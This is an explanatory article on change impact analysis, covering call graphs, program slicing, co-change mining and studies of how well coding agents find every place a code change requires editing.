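# Can coding agents anticipate the ripple effects of their own changes?

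## What else must change when code changes

A large program consists of many files, and changing one often requires changing others. If a programmer changes what a piece of code returns, the code that uses the result may also need to change, along with the tests that check it and the documentation that describes it. Software engineers call the work of finding these other places change impact analysis, and they have studied it since the 1970s. Language models now carry out whole programming tasks, so a model that edits one part of a program must also find the other parts that need to change.

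Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. The history is a series of commits, each of which records the state of the files at one moment. The glossary of Git, the usual tool for keeping such histories, defines a commit as "a single point in the Git history". A function is a named piece of code that takes some input and returns a result, and any code that uses the function is one of its callers. A test suite is a collection of small programs, called tests, that run parts of the project. A test passes if the results match what the programmers expect and fails if they don't.

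A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository in a loop, calling tools to open and write files, execute commands and run tests until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition (*The End of Code Review*, 2026). OpenAI Codex and Claude Code are examples. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs of two agents on 1,231 programming tasks. The median run took 52 steps, and the median number of edits was two. Agents therefore spend most of a run reading, searching and running code, which is when they can discover what else their edits require.

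### Seeds and impact sets

The seed change is the edit that directly carries out a request. The impact set is everything else that someone must change or create because of it. Change impact analysis is any method for estimating that set.

Later work tends to repeat the definition of impact analysis from Arnold and Bohner's *Software Change Impact Analysis* (1996), a collection of research papers. As quoted in full in Jönsson and Lindvall's *Impact Analysis*, the term covers both "identifying the potential consequences, including side effects and ripple effects, of a change" and "estimating what needs to be modified to accomplish a change" before the change is made. Jönsson and Lindvall explain that a side effect is unintended behaviour caused by a modification, which programmers should avoid. A ripple effect is unavoidable because it follows from how the parts of the system are connected,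 so someone has to find it and deal with it.

Analysts usually work outward from the seed. As *Towards rational and minimal change propagation in model evolution* (2014) describes it, the analyst reads the request, identifies the first items it affects, and follows their relations to other items until no further items depend on those already reached. Arnold and Bohner had already named the stages in *Impact Analysis*, a paper published three years before their book. The starting impact set contains what people first think the change affects. The estimated impact set adds what the analysis finds. The actual impact set contains what people modified to make the change. In these terms, the seed is roughly the starting set, and the impact set is the actual set minus the seed.

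Ideally, the estimate matches the actual set of changes. Arnold and Bohner did not expect that to happen often; their expected case was an estimate that "approximates, and falls short of, what needs to be changed". Jönsson and Lindvall cite a late-1990s study in which practitioners on an industrial project underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three.

In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) labelled the changes in 263 bug-fixing commits from 22 open-source Java projects by hand. They found 498 seeds and 1,327 impacted changes, meaning changes that the seeds had made necessary, or about 2.7 for every seed. This ratio describes only fixes that had consequences, because the team dropped 117 of the 400 commits in their sample for lacking either a seed or an impacted change. The team also left out test files, which lowers the count. Still,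 a change that makes others necessary usually requires more than one.

### An invented example: from euros to cents

In this invented example, an online shop has a function, `order_total`, that adds up the prices in an order and returns the sum in euros, such as 12.50. The shop's programmers ask a coding agent to make the function return whole cents, because whole numbers avoid rounding errors. The seed change takes a line or two, and the function now returns 1250 for the same order. Eight other changes must follow.

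| What must follow | What goes wrong otherwise | How somebody can notice the link |
|---|---|---|
| Caller 1: the checkout page | Customers see a price of €1250 | Reading the code |
| Caller 2: the invoice code | Invoices ask for a hundred times too much | Reading the code |
| A test that expects 12.50 | The test fails | Running the code |
| An export template that fetches the field by its name, written in a string | The accountants' spreadsheet shows 1250 euros | Running the code |
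| The free-shipping threshold, 50, in a settings file | Every order of 50 cents or more ships free | Past commits |
| A documentation page | Other programmers go on expecting euros | Meaning only |
| A database migration script, which does not exist yet | Old orders stay in euros while new ones arrive in cents | Meaning only |
| A test that checks "total is above zero" | The test passes even if the function returns the wrong unit | Meaning only |

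The two callers are easy to find because they call `order_total` by name. This is a structural dependence, meaning a link that anyone can read from the code, such as a call, an import or the use of a field. The export template is harder to find because the program creates the link only when it runs. Software that follows calls will miss it, but a plain text search for the name would find it, if the agent thinks to run one. Running the export produces the wrong amount without crashing, so somebody has to look at the spreadsheet to notice the error.

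Suppose that programmers have twice changed how the shop computes totals, and each time adjusted the threshold in the settings file in the same commit. This is co-change, the tendency of two files to change together whether or not the code links them. The commit history has no such pattern for the last three items. A reader has to understand that the documentation page describes this number and that the old totals in the database no longer match the code. The weak test is the hardest of the eight to notice because it passed before the change and still passes. It would accept either 1250 or 12.50, the total in the old unit. This is called a stale test, and some benchmarks treat it as a separate category.

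The sorting in the last column adapts a scheme from research on coupling, or how strongly parts of a program are connected. *An Empirical Study on the Developers' Perception of Software Coupling* (Bavota, Dit and colleagues, 2013) measured four kinds of link between the classes (bundles of related functions and data) of three Java programs. Structural links came from the code, dynamic links from running it, logical links from past commits, and semantic links from similar words in names and comments. Fregnan, Baum and colleagues (2018) arrived at the same four groups in a literature review. "Meaning" in the table covers more than shared vocabulary, because a change may require a script that doesn't exist yet, and comparing words can't reveal that.

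Bavota and colleagues found that these kinds of evidence overlap only in part. Calls in the code accounted for 84 to 89 percent of the links that showed up when the programs ran, but for only 24, 37 and 52 percent of the pairs of classes that had repeatedly changed together in the three programs. Each program had only 52 to 180 such pairs, and classes that changed together in the past may not do so again. Still, an agent that only follows calls would have missed about half or more of those pairs in each program.

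The list of eight is also only one of several possible answers. The shop's third caller, the shipping rule, compares the total with a threshold in the settings file. If the agent changes the threshold, the shipping rule needs no edit, so even a direct caller of the changed function may lie outside the impact set. The agent could instead leave the settings file alone and make the rule divide the total by 100. Arnold and Bohner noted that the actual impact set is normally not unique because such choices exist. Developers can also disagree about whether a given follow-up was necessary.

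### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the agent makes the seed change and then edits six other places. Five of them are right: both callers, the failing test, the export template and the documentation page. The agent should not have edited the sixth, a function that adds up loyalty points, because it has a similar name but nothing to do with money. The agent also misses the threshold, the migration script and the weak test.

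Precision is the share of the edited places that really belonged to the impact set. Recall is the share of the impact set that the agent found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

- precision = 5/6 ≈ 0.83
- recall = 5/8 ≈ 0.63
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 10/14 ≈ 0.71

The 10 in the last line is twice the number of right edits, and the 14 is the six edits the agent made plus the eight it should have made. The same measures apply to a list of predictions. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) gives Bohner's names for the two kinds of error. If the agent's edits were predictions, the loyalty function would belong to the false positive impact set and the three missed items to the false negative impact set.

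The harmonic mean prevents an agent from scoring well on one measure by giving up the other. If the shop's repository had 1,000 places to edit and an agent changed all of them, its recall would be 1.0 and its precision 0.008. The ordinary average of those two numbers is about 0.50, while the F1 is 0.016.

Precision, recall and F1 don't measure how much each item matters, and a single missed item can do enough harm to outweigh all the correct edits. Suppose a better agent edits seven of the eight places, touches nothing else, and misses only the free-shipping threshold. Its precision is 1, its recall 0.875 and its F1 0.93. But the threshold is still in euros while the other parts now use cents, so the shop pays the postage on nearly every order. The shop would have been better off if the agent had done nothing, because all the parts used euros before the change.

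Something similar happened to Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012. Knight wanted to replace some old code in its order router and to switch on the new code with the flag that had once activated the old code. According to findings by the regulator, the SEC, quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers. Some orders then triggered the old function, which the SEC found had been defective since 2005, when Knight broke it by moving a section of code. Knight had left the function in place, though nobody meant to use it again. Advisor.ca reported that Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Updating seven of the eight servers amounts to a recall of 0.875. The mistake happened while installing code rather than editing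 it, but the flag was safe to reuse only if every server had the new version.

### Three questions about an agent

The question "Can the agent handle ripple effects?" is too vague to test. It covers at least three separate questions, and an agent may do well on one and badly on another.

One way to test anticipation is to give an agent the seed change and ask it to name the impact set before it edits anything else. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) includes such a task, edit2ripple, with 58 samples from real projects. Each sample supplies one file, the edit to it and the intention behind the edit, and the agent must find the other source and test files that the edit affects. In the shop example, these would include the callers and the tests but not the documentation page. Silva and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations and could predict, better than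 chance, the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps away, such as whether the program would then pass its tests. This suggests that a model can carry information about a program it has not yet written, but predicting that the tests will pass does not identify the eight places in the shop example.

An agent may start without a list of effects and discover them while working. A compiler error, failing test or crash that shows something else must change is a failure signal. For example, the test that still expects 12.50 will fail as soon as the agent runs the suite. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that even an unsuccessful repair can yield evidence for the next attempt. But agents don't always find the right files by exploring. Qin and Xie examined logs of agents on 287 samples from their other tasks, which start from a proposed change, a reviewer's comment or an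 error message. In 27 to 35 percent of the samples, the agent never touched any of the files it needed. Leaving the free-shipping threshold at 50 also causes no failure signal, so an agent that waits for one won't change it.

A change is correct if the program then behaves as the available checks require, and complete if nothing that had to change was left unchanged. If no test covers shipping or loyalty points, the agent that edited six places can pass every test in the shop's suite with three of the eight items still undone. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, includes a failure category for this, "partial fix / incomplete coverage". One typical sign is that an agent updates the output in one data format but not the other.

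A missed change can stay hidden for some time. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, made a change that passed the tests for its own task and for the next one. The change fixed only the symptoms those tests checked and left a module-wide requirement unmet. When the agent later built on its own code, it failed a task it could solve when it started from the human developers' version.

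## Dependence that can be read from the code

The most direct way to find what else must change is to follow structural dependences, such as the invoice code's call to `order_total`. Software can collect these links without information about the program's purpose, so researchers tried early on to automate the search.

*Ripple effect analysis of software maintenance* (Yau, Collofello and MacGregor, 1978) was one of the first attempts to trace ripple effects through code. *Methodology for Software Maintenance* (Yau, 1984), a report to the US Air Force, describes a later form of the method. It treats the edit as a possible source of errors and traces those errors through the code, first inside one module and then from module to module. *Some Stability Measures for Software Maintenance* turned the idea into a score for a program's resistance to ripple effects. *Computing ripple effect for software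 maintenance* (Black, 2001) reworked the algorithm so that a computer could run it.

A score can show that a module is risky to edit, but not which places need attention. Much of the research has been about scores. Kretsou, Arvanitou and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis*, reviewed 111 papers and found four quantities that researchers try to measure: how likely an item is to change at all, how likely it is to change because something else did, how much of it changes, and how easy it is to change. Only the second, which they call instability, is about ripple effects, and they think researchers have already studied its metrics more than enough.

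The methods below all analyse code, following links from one unit to the next to produce lists of places, mostly functions or classes. *A taxonomy for software change impact analysis* (Lehnert, 2011) gives criteria for comparing such methods, including the material they analyse, the size of the units they report and the technique they use.

### Following the calls

A call graph has a node for each function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. To compute a closure over the graph, a tool starts with the seed and adds every function that calls the seed or that the seed calls, then repeats this for each function it adds until it finds no new ones.

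Suppose that a simplified version of the shop has 14 functions, two of them tests. The set then grows like this:

| Round | Functions that join | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `order_total` | It is the seed | 1 |
| 1 | `checkout_page`, `make_invoice`, `shipping_rule`, both tests | They call `order_total` | 6 |
| 1 | `line_price` | `order_total` calls it | 7 |
| 2 | `handle_request`, `nightly_jobs`, `product_page` | They call `checkout_page`, `make_invoice` and `line_price` | 10 |
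| 3 | `login_page`, `search_page`, `clean_logs` | `handle_request` calls the two pages, `nightly_jobs` calls `clean_logs` | 13 |
| 4 | `check_password` | `login_page` calls it | 14 |
| 5 | None | The closure stops | 14 |

After four rounds, the closure that began with a change to the unit of a price includes the function that checks passwords. It contains 13 functions besides the seed, and four of them are in the impact set: the checkout page, the invoice code and the two tests. The other four items in the impact set (the export template, the threshold, the documentation page and the missing migration script) are not functions in the graph, so the closure misses them. Precision is therefore 4/13, or about 0.31, and recall is 4/8, or 0.5.

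The results depend heavily on the direction of the search. If the tool follows only callers, it stops after two rounds with seven functions besides the seed. Recall is still 0.5, but precision rises to 0.57. If it follows only callees, it finds `line_price` but nothing that needs an edit. Following callers works better here because they receive the changed result. Callees matter when the changed function passes them different inputs or needs them to supply something new.

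### Slicing and recorded runs

A call graph shows that one function calls another, but not what it does with the result. Program slicing works on individual statements. A forward slice from a statement contains everything that the statement's result could influence. Here is a possible version of `shipping_rule`:

```
1  total = order_total(order)
2  threshold = settings["free_shipping"]
3  items = len(order)
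4  if total >= threshold:
5      message = "Free shipping"
6  else:
7      message = "Postage extra"
8  print(message)
9  print(items)
```

A slicing tool follows two kinds of dependence. A data dependence exists when one line uses a value that another line sets. A control dependence exists when a condition decides whether a line runs. Starting from line 1, the tool adds line 4, which uses `total`. The condition in line 4 decides whether line 5 or line 7 runs, so the tool adds both. It then adds line 8, which prints the message they set. Lines 2, 3 and 9 stay out of the slice because they would do the same thing whatever `order_total` returned.

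Slicing analyzes code in more detail than a closure does, but it often produces a long list. Law and Rothermel (2003), in *Whole Program Path-Based Dynamic Impact Analysis*, compared the two on a 136-function program from the European Space Agency. They used both methods on 36 versions, each with one known fault, to list the functions a repair might affect. Their closure followed only callees and listed about six functions on average. The slices averaged about 48, roughly a third of the program, and reached 120 in two versions.

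Law and Rothermel's own method, PathImpact, uses recordings of a program's calls and returns. When one function is changed, it lists the functions that the program called after that one, plus those it later returned to. On average, the list was 51 percent as long as the slice with recordings of a single run, and 87 percent as long with recordings of a whole test suite. The list includes only functions that ran in a recording, so `make_invoice` would be missing if nobody had recorded a run that produced invoices.

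Detailed graphs also take longer to build. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* reports that one tool, which built a statement-level graph first, needed over 40 hours for a project of about 134,000 lines. Simpler call graphs for the same project took 11 seconds or less.

### Comparing two versions of a program

Ren, Shah and colleagues (2003) objected in *Chianti* that following only callees, directly or indirectly, is unsound because a change can also affect callers. Their tool of the same name compares a Java program before and after an edit and reports which tests the edit may affect.

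Chianti first breaks the edit into small units called atomic changes, such as adding an empty class or changing the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class). It then builds a call graph for each test in the old version. A test counts as affected if its graph contains a method that the programmer changed or deleted, or a call that would now run a different method. Finally, Chianti builds a call graph for each affected test in the new version and lists the atomic changes that could have altered that test's behaviour.

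A call can start running a different method even if nobody edits it. Suppose a class has a method `send` that accepts any message, and a programmer adds a second `send` for urgent messages. Existing calls that pass an urgent message will now run the new method. Chianti reports the methods containing those calls as changed, even though their text is unchanged.

Ren and colleagues tried Chianti on Daikon, a Java program that looks for rules other programs obey as they run. They split Daikon's history into roughly weekly edits. In the first half of 2002, on average, an edit affected 62.4 percent of the tests, and 5.9 percent of its atomic changes were relevant to each affected test. Over the whole year, the averages were 52 percent and 3.95 percent. After a typical week, a developer could therefore skip about half the tests and would need to look at about one change in 25 to explain a failure.

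In one week of April 2002, Daikon's programmers made 212 atomic changes, and Chianti found no affected tests because no test ran the changed code. The test results would therefore have been the same whether or not the changes were correct.

An affected test doesn't necessarily fail. In the shop, Chianti's method would list the weak test along with the one that expects 12.50, so a programmer would have a reason to look at the weak test even though it passes. But the method needs a finished edit to compare with the original code, and it doesn't list other code that needs to change. Turver (1993) had already observed that existing ripple-effect methods were most usable late in the maintenance process.

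### Inspecting one neighbour at a time

A developer can also decide at each step whether the search should continue. *JRipples* (Buckner, Buchta and Petrenko, 2005) presented a tool for this that came out of work by the software researcher Václav Rajlich. According to the tool's manual, the developer starts with the classes the change request concerns, inspects each class that depends on or supports them, and adds it to the impact set if it has to change. This continues until no classes are left to inspect. The tool can also work with units smaller than classes.

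JRipples' *EIG incremental change marks* defines the five marks that the tool uses to track the search. "Blank" means that the search has not reached a component, and "Next" means that the developer should inspect it. After inspecting it, the developer marks it "Impacted", "Unchanged" or "Propagating". A propagating component needs no edit itself but may pass the effect on to its neighbours.

In the shop's code, the developer marks `order_total` as impacted, and its six neighbours become candidates. The developer marks the checkout page, the invoice code and both tests as impacted, and `line_price` as unchanged. If the shop plans to convert the threshold to cents, the developer marks `shipping_rule` as propagating. That leaves `handle_request` and `nightly_jobs` to inspect, and both are unchanged. The search ends after eight inspections, without the developer opening the login page or the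 password check.

The settings file would not be in JRipples' graph, because the graph contains only Java code. But a developer who opens `shipping_rule` will see the comparison with the threshold and can then look up its value. A coding agent could do the same, since it can read the code at each step. However, one wrong "Unchanged" can stop the search from reaching other affected code. If the developer dismisses `shipping_rule` after a quick look, the procedure gives them no other reason to open the settings file.

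### Lists that are too long or too short

An over-approximation contains everything that a change affects, plus some code that it doesn't. The extra code is usually code that a tool can reach by following links but where the change makes no difference. Suppose the shop adds a function that calls `order_total` for every order and returns the ten largest orders. After the change, the function receives numbers a hundred times bigger but returns the same ten orders. Both a closure and a slice would include the function, because it calls the seed directly and uses the result. To leave it out, a tool would have to work out that multiplying every total by 100 keeps the orders in the same sequence.

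An under-approximation leaves out something that the change does affect. One common cause is reflection, which lets a program look up a function by name while it runs. A settings file can also hide a link, for example by naming the payment service that the program should load. The link may also lead into another repository. If the shop has a phone app that fetches the total from the server, the app will show €1250, but searching the server's code won't find the line that displays it. JRipples, for instance, analyses only one project at a time.

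A list of tests predicted to fail after a change can include tests that pass and omit tests that fail. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* gives an example in which a power function calls a multiplication function, `mul`, in the ordinary way, and another function, `op`, calls it through reflection. If someone introduces an error into `mul`, following its callers leads to the tests of `mul` and the power function, but the tests that fail are those of `mul` and `op`.

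The study then measured this trade-off by introducing about 17,000 small errors into ten Java projects and checking which tests failed. The simplest graphs contained only direct calls, and a richer kind added links between general methods and the specialised versions that can replace them. For one type of error in Gson, a Google library, the richer graph raised the share of predictions that missed no failing test from 36 to 93 percent, but lowered precision from 0.43 to 0.17. Across the projects, a simple graph most often had the best F1. These figures don't measure recall for real impact sets, because a failing test only stands in for an edit that somebody would have to make.

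Because "a perfect dependency analysis may be impossible", JRipples lets developers combine several ways of building the graph, so that one may find links that another misses. This can make the list more complete, but each added link can also bring in code that the change doesn't affect.

### Why no tool can always be exact

Suppose a tool could correctly determine, for any program and any edit, whether the edit changes what the program does. Now take an arbitrary program, P, and write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints an order total. Edit `order_total` to return cents.

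If P finishes, the edit changes the second program's output from 12.50 to 1250. If P runs forever, the second program never reaches the line that prints the total, so the edit makes no difference. The perfect tool would therefore reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question correctly for every P, so the perfect tool can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

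The proof allows exact answers for particular programs, and a tool may well get every function in a small shop's code right. But a tool that always answers must sometimes include unaffected behaviour or leave out affected behaviour. This applies to language models too, since they are also programs. Law and Rothermel cite undecidability as one reason true impact is hard to measure, and they compared the tools' lists with one another instead.

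### "Follow every reference and nothing is missed"

A programmer might accept a long list in return for a complete one, and argue that an agent will miss nothing if it follows every reference. That argument needs four premises:

1. Everything that must change depends on the seed, either directly or through other code.
2. Every such dependence appears in the code as a reference that a tool can follow.
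3. The agent has access to all the code that contains these references.
4. The agent recognises what must change at each place it reaches.

The conclusion would follow if all four premises were true. The phone app is a counterexample to the third, and the weak test casts doubt on the fourth, because an agent can easily open a passing test and see nothing wrong with it.

The second premise fails for the export template, which depends on `order_total` but looks up the field using a name inside a string. Even a text search for that name would miss the template if it built the name from two pieces, such as "order_" and "total". Most methods also don't cover files of this kind. *Rule-based Impact Analysis for Heterogeneous Software Artifacts* (Lehnert, Farooq and Riebisch, 2013) reports that only 19 of 150 approaches reviewed could analyse two or more types of artefact.

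The first premise fails for the threshold. The number in the settings file is 50 no matter what `order_total` returns, which is why line 2 of `shipping_rule` was not in the slice. The change does affect line 4, which compares the two numbers. The shop can repair that comparison by editing the threshold, even though the change did not affect it. Tracing effects leads the agent only as far as `shipping_rule`, and the agent then has to decide where to make the repair.

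One could try to defend the premise by also searching backwards from each affected line to everything it reads. That search would lead from line 4 to line 2 and then to the threshold, if the tool can read the settings file. It would also return every other value the affected lines use and the code that produces those values. In a large program, the agent would get a long list of candidates with no sign that the threshold is more urgent than the rest.

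## Files that change together in a project's history

The free-shipping threshold is hard to find by following references, but the shop's programmers adjusted it in both earlier commits that changed the totals. A tool that reads the commit history can find this pattern without analysing any code. It could then pick the settings file out of the long list that a backward search returns.

Researchers also call co-change "evolutionary coupling" or "logical coupling". The second term can be confusing because it has two meanings. Gall, Hajek and Jazayeri (1998) used it for links they detected in a product's release history, while *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005) uses it for links found by analysing the program.

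Files can change together without any reference between them. In June 2002, a developer of the Mozilla web browser fixed a bug that let very large fonts use up all the memory. The patch limited the font size in the version of Mozilla that used the gtk toolkit. Twenty-three minutes later, somebody commented, "The patch misses the Xlib gfx version." That version, for another toolkit called Xlib, needed the same limit. Ying, Murphy and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting Source Code Changes by Mining Change History*, report that the two versions' font files had changed together 41 times, although neither file referred to the other, because they belonged to different configurations of the browser.

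The code can also link files that rarely change together. One class in Eclipse, a programming environment, referred to 93 other classes, and 45 classes referred to it. Ying and colleagues looked at a task that involved this class. The tool used the project's history to list three other classes that had each changed with it at least ten times. The developers' solution included all three, along with four classes that had not changed with it often enough to be listed.

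### Support, confidence and lift

Online shops use association-rule mining to tell customers that people who bought one book also bought another. Applied to a repository, the method treats each commit as a purchase and each changed file as an item. A rule "A → B" means that commits changing A also tend to change B.

Suppose a project has 1,000 commits. File A changes in 40 of them, file B in 50, and both change in 30.

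- Support is the share of all commits that change both files: 30/1,000 = 3 percent.
- The confidence of A → B is the share of A's commits that also change B: 30/40 = 0.75.
- Lift is the confidence divided by how often B changes overall: 0.75/0.05 = 15.

If the two files were unrelated, B would change in about two of A's 40 commits (5 percent). It changed in 30, which is 15 times as many. Confidence depends on the direction of the rule (B → A has a confidence of only 0.6), but support and lift are the same in both directions.

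A third file, C, is a list of release notes that changes in 900 of the 1,000 commits, including 32 of the 40 that change A. The confidence of A → C is 0.8, so a tool that ranks files by confidence would put C above B. But C changes in 90 percent of all commits, so the lift is only 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. This means that C is slightly less likely to change in commits that change A than in commits overall.

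Ying and colleagues rejected confidence for this reason and used only support, but that doesn't solve the problem because A and C also have the higher support. The team also tried a statistical test that compares the observed number of shared commits with the number expected by chance, but it produced few patterns. In a large project, the expected number for most pairs of files is close to zero, and the test doesn't work well on such small numbers.

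Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, found components that often change together in real plugins for Claude Code, which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that extend the agent. A plugin may contain skills (instructions that Claude loads when they suit the task), agents (definitions of helpers that handle a subtask separately), commands (prompts that users call by name), hooks (shell commands that run automatically at fixed points) and settings for connecting to outside tools. The team counted how often two kinds of component changed in the same pull request, a set of changes that a project reviews and accepts as a unit.

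| Rule | Confidence | How often the second component changes overall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents → skills | 56.6% | about 73% | 0.78 |
| Outside-tool settings → skills | 47.2% | about 73% | 0.65 |
| Commands → skills | 46.5% | about 73% | 0.64 |
| Hooks → skills | 43.2% | about 73% | 0.59 |
| Agents → commands | 32.7% | about 23% | 1.40 |

The four rules with the highest confidence all have a lift below 1. Skills changed in most pull requests, so they often changed alongside other components. Agents and commands have the lowest confidence in the table, but they are the only pair that changed together more often than chance. One reason Hereiz and colleagues found is that agent and command files mention each other by name, so anyone who renames one has to edit the other.

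Lift also depends on which commits the miner counts. In the invented project, 60 commits change A, B or both. If the miner counted only those 60, the confidence of A → B would still be 0.75, but the lift would fall from 15 to 0.9 because B changes in 50 of them. Hereiz and colleagues counted 10,679 pull requests to plugins rather than all the work in the repositories, so their lifts may be lower than they would be for the same pairs over a full history.

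Even a lift well above 1 doesn't show that one edit required the other. Within skills, Python scripts and supporting text files had a lift of 1.58. Hereiz and colleagues found 1,908 pull requests that changed both a script and a text file in the same skill, but all of these files already existed in only 323 of them. The others involved new files, so they are little evidence of what an edit to existing code requires. The team read 64 of the 323 and found a real dependency in 50. In the other 14, the change to the script was not the reason for the change to the text. In one of the 50, a developer changed the name of a language model in a script and also had to change it in 24 instruction files.

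### Predicting the rest of a commit

Zimmermann and colleagues credit Gall, Hajek and Jazayeri with the first use of release data to detect coupling between modules, but note that they did not test whether the coupling could predict later changes. Ying and colleagues tested this on Mozilla and Eclipse. They collected sets of files that had often changed together before a cutoff date. For each task developers completed after that date, they took one of the changed files and used the sets to predict the others.

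Average precision was about 0.5 for Mozilla and 0.3 for Eclipse, and average recall was 0.2 to 0.3 for Mozilla and 0.1 to 0.2 for Eclipse. These averages leave out tasks in which no changed file belonged to a known pattern. For Mozilla, only 337 to 487 of 827 tasks remained, depending on how many shared commits the tool required, so recall over all the tasks would have been considerably lower. Even in the remaining tasks, about 40 percent of the files in Mozilla and 60 percent in Eclipse were impossible for the tool to find, whichever file it started from.

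Ying and colleagues argue that such a tool can still be useful if its correct suggestions save more work than its wrong ones create. Most kinds of suggestion in their sample involved files that were also linked in the code, but some would have been hard to find by following references. For example, hiding Mozilla's tab bar by default required edits to a menu file, a schema file and a JavaScript file, and the tool connected files across these formats.

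*Mining Software Repositories to Assist Developers and Support Managers* (Hassan, 2004) models the search for other items to change as a series of queries to a tool. The developer changes one item, asks the tool what else to change, and asks again for each correct suggestion. When the tool has no more useful suggestions, the developer consults a "Guru", which may be a senior colleague, a test suite or a compiler. In Hassan's example, a task requires changes to A, B, C and D. The developer changes A, and the tool suggests B. A colleague then points out C, which the tool missed, and the tool suggests D once C is changed. The tool has found two of the three remaining items, so its recall is 2/3. It also made three wrong suggestions, so its precision is 2/5.

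This measure of recall is more generous than that of Ying and colleagues, who queried the tool only once per starting file. But it is closer to how an agent would work, since an agent can repeat the search after every edit. To compare possible tools, Hassan and Richard Holt replayed the recorded changes of five open-source systems with a combined history of more than 40 years. Past co-changes combined with code layout (which file or directory contains an item) guided the search better than simple static dependences did.

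Zimmermann and colleagues built a tool called ROSE that suggests functions and variables as well as files. They tested it on eight open-source projects, including Eclipse, the GCC compiler and the Python language. For each commit in the test period, ROSE could learn only from earlier commits. The averages were:

| What ROSE received | How often it made a suggestion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
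| One changed item | 66% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| All changed items but one | 3% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| The complete commit | 2%, all counted as false alarms | n/a | n/a |

In the first test, ROSE needed only one earlier commit and a confidence of 0.1 to make a suggestion. When it made suggestions, its top three included a correct one 70 percent of the time. Precision and recall cover only the cases in which ROSE made a suggestion. If recall is counted as zero for the remaining third, overall recall is roughly 0.22.

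Files are easier to predict than functions. In a 2004 conference paper with the same title, Zimmermann and colleagues reported that ROSE could predict 26 percent of the further files to be changed, but only 15 percent of the exact functions or variables. But a file name is less useful to a developer, who still has to find the right place inside the file.

ROSE required at least three earlier commits and a confidence of 0.9 before it warned about a missing change. In the shop, the totals and the threshold changed together in both relevant commits, so the confidence is 1.0 but the count is only two. ROSE would suggest the threshold after a programmer edited `order_total`, but it would not warn a programmer about to commit without changing the threshold.

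Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that developers should take ROSE's warnings seriously because only 2 percent of complete commits caused a false alarm. But the share of warnings that are false also depends on how often developers forget a change. If 100 of 1,000 commits each lacked one necessary change, ROSE, at its average rates, would warn about three of the incomplete commits and 18 of the 900 complete ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. However, some warnings counted as false alarms in the experiment may have been correct, because the test assumed that the developers had forgotten nothing.

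### Commits that mislead the miner

A commit that changes three files gives the miner three pairs, while one that reformats 500 files gives it 124,750. If the shop's programmers had reformatted all their code and settings twice, every pair of files would share at least two commits, the same number that links the totals to the threshold. Ying and colleagues therefore ignored commits with more than 100 files, and ROSE ignored changes to more than 30 items. But a strict limit can also remove real ripple effects. One Eclipse fix in Ying and colleagues' sample, for example, required edits to 29 files.

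Small commits can also mix unrelated work, which makes them hard for a miner to filter and for a person to label. If a programmer fixes the login page and the invoice layout and commits them together, the miner counts a co-change. Requiring a minimum number of shared commits removes the pair if this happens once, but not if the programmer does it regularly. If somebody changes the totals on Monday and the threshold in a separate commit on Tuesday, ROSE would miss the link, because it related only changes within one commit. Counting whole pull requests would catch the link if both commits were in the same one, but it also gives unrelated edits more chances to appear together.

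Young projects have fewer commits to learn from. In Eclipse, ROSE came close to its best precision and recall in less than a month, but Eclipse had many developers, and a project with fewer might need years to produce as many commits. New code is a problem even in old projects, because a new function has no history. ROSE's average recall was 44 percent for commits that only changed existing items and 25 percent for those that added or deleted something.

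ROSE can partly work around this by learning rules about additions. If the shop had added a script to its `migrations` folder each time it changed how it stored prices, ROSE could suggest adding another. The programmer or agent would still have to work out what the new script should do.

A long history can also mislead. ROSE's predictions for GCC got worse after version 3.0, which Zimmermann and colleagues attribute to outdated patterns. For Eclipse, which its developers often restructured, giving more weight to recent commits raised recall from 0.24 to 0.28 in cases with more than ten possible suggestions. The same adjustment made almost no difference for GCC.

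Past omissions are harder to correct because the miner counts them as normal changes. Suppose all 40 changes to file A should have included an update to a documentation page, but the developers updated it only eight times. The confidence is then 0.2, and a tool with ROSE's settings would never warn about the page. If a researcher tested the tool on another commit where the developers forgot the page, a correct suggestion to update it would count as an error.

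Zimmermann and colleagues did not assess the quality of past commits. They argue that competent programmers make more good changes than bad ones, so a tool has more good examples than bad to learn from. That may be true of a project as a whole, but if most of the programmers neglect a particular task, the tool will have more bad examples of it than good.

### Version history as evidence for agents

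An agent can use Git to list the commits that changed a file, then read the edits and commit messages instead of relying on these statistics. Two shared commits are weak statistical evidence, but the agent might learn from either one that a programmer adjusted the threshold because the totals had changed. It could also recognise a mass reformatting and ignore it.

Experiments on how well agents find the files to change don't always give them the project's history. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, asked agents which files they would need to change for 105 issues in three Python projects. Every issue required changes to more than one file. Without access to the repository, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had an F1 of 0.199 for source files. Its F1 rose to 0.677 when it could explore the repository by running Python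 code over many turns. Codex with a larger model reached 0.751. But each agent worked in a copy of the repository with only one commit, so it could not look up which files had changed together before.

All the methods largely missed new files and narrative documentation. Fattha and colleagues point out that documentation often changes with code that has no static link to it, so past commits might help an agent find the right page if earlier developers kept it up to date. RIPPLE, a more recent tool for predicting affected code, does use co-change.

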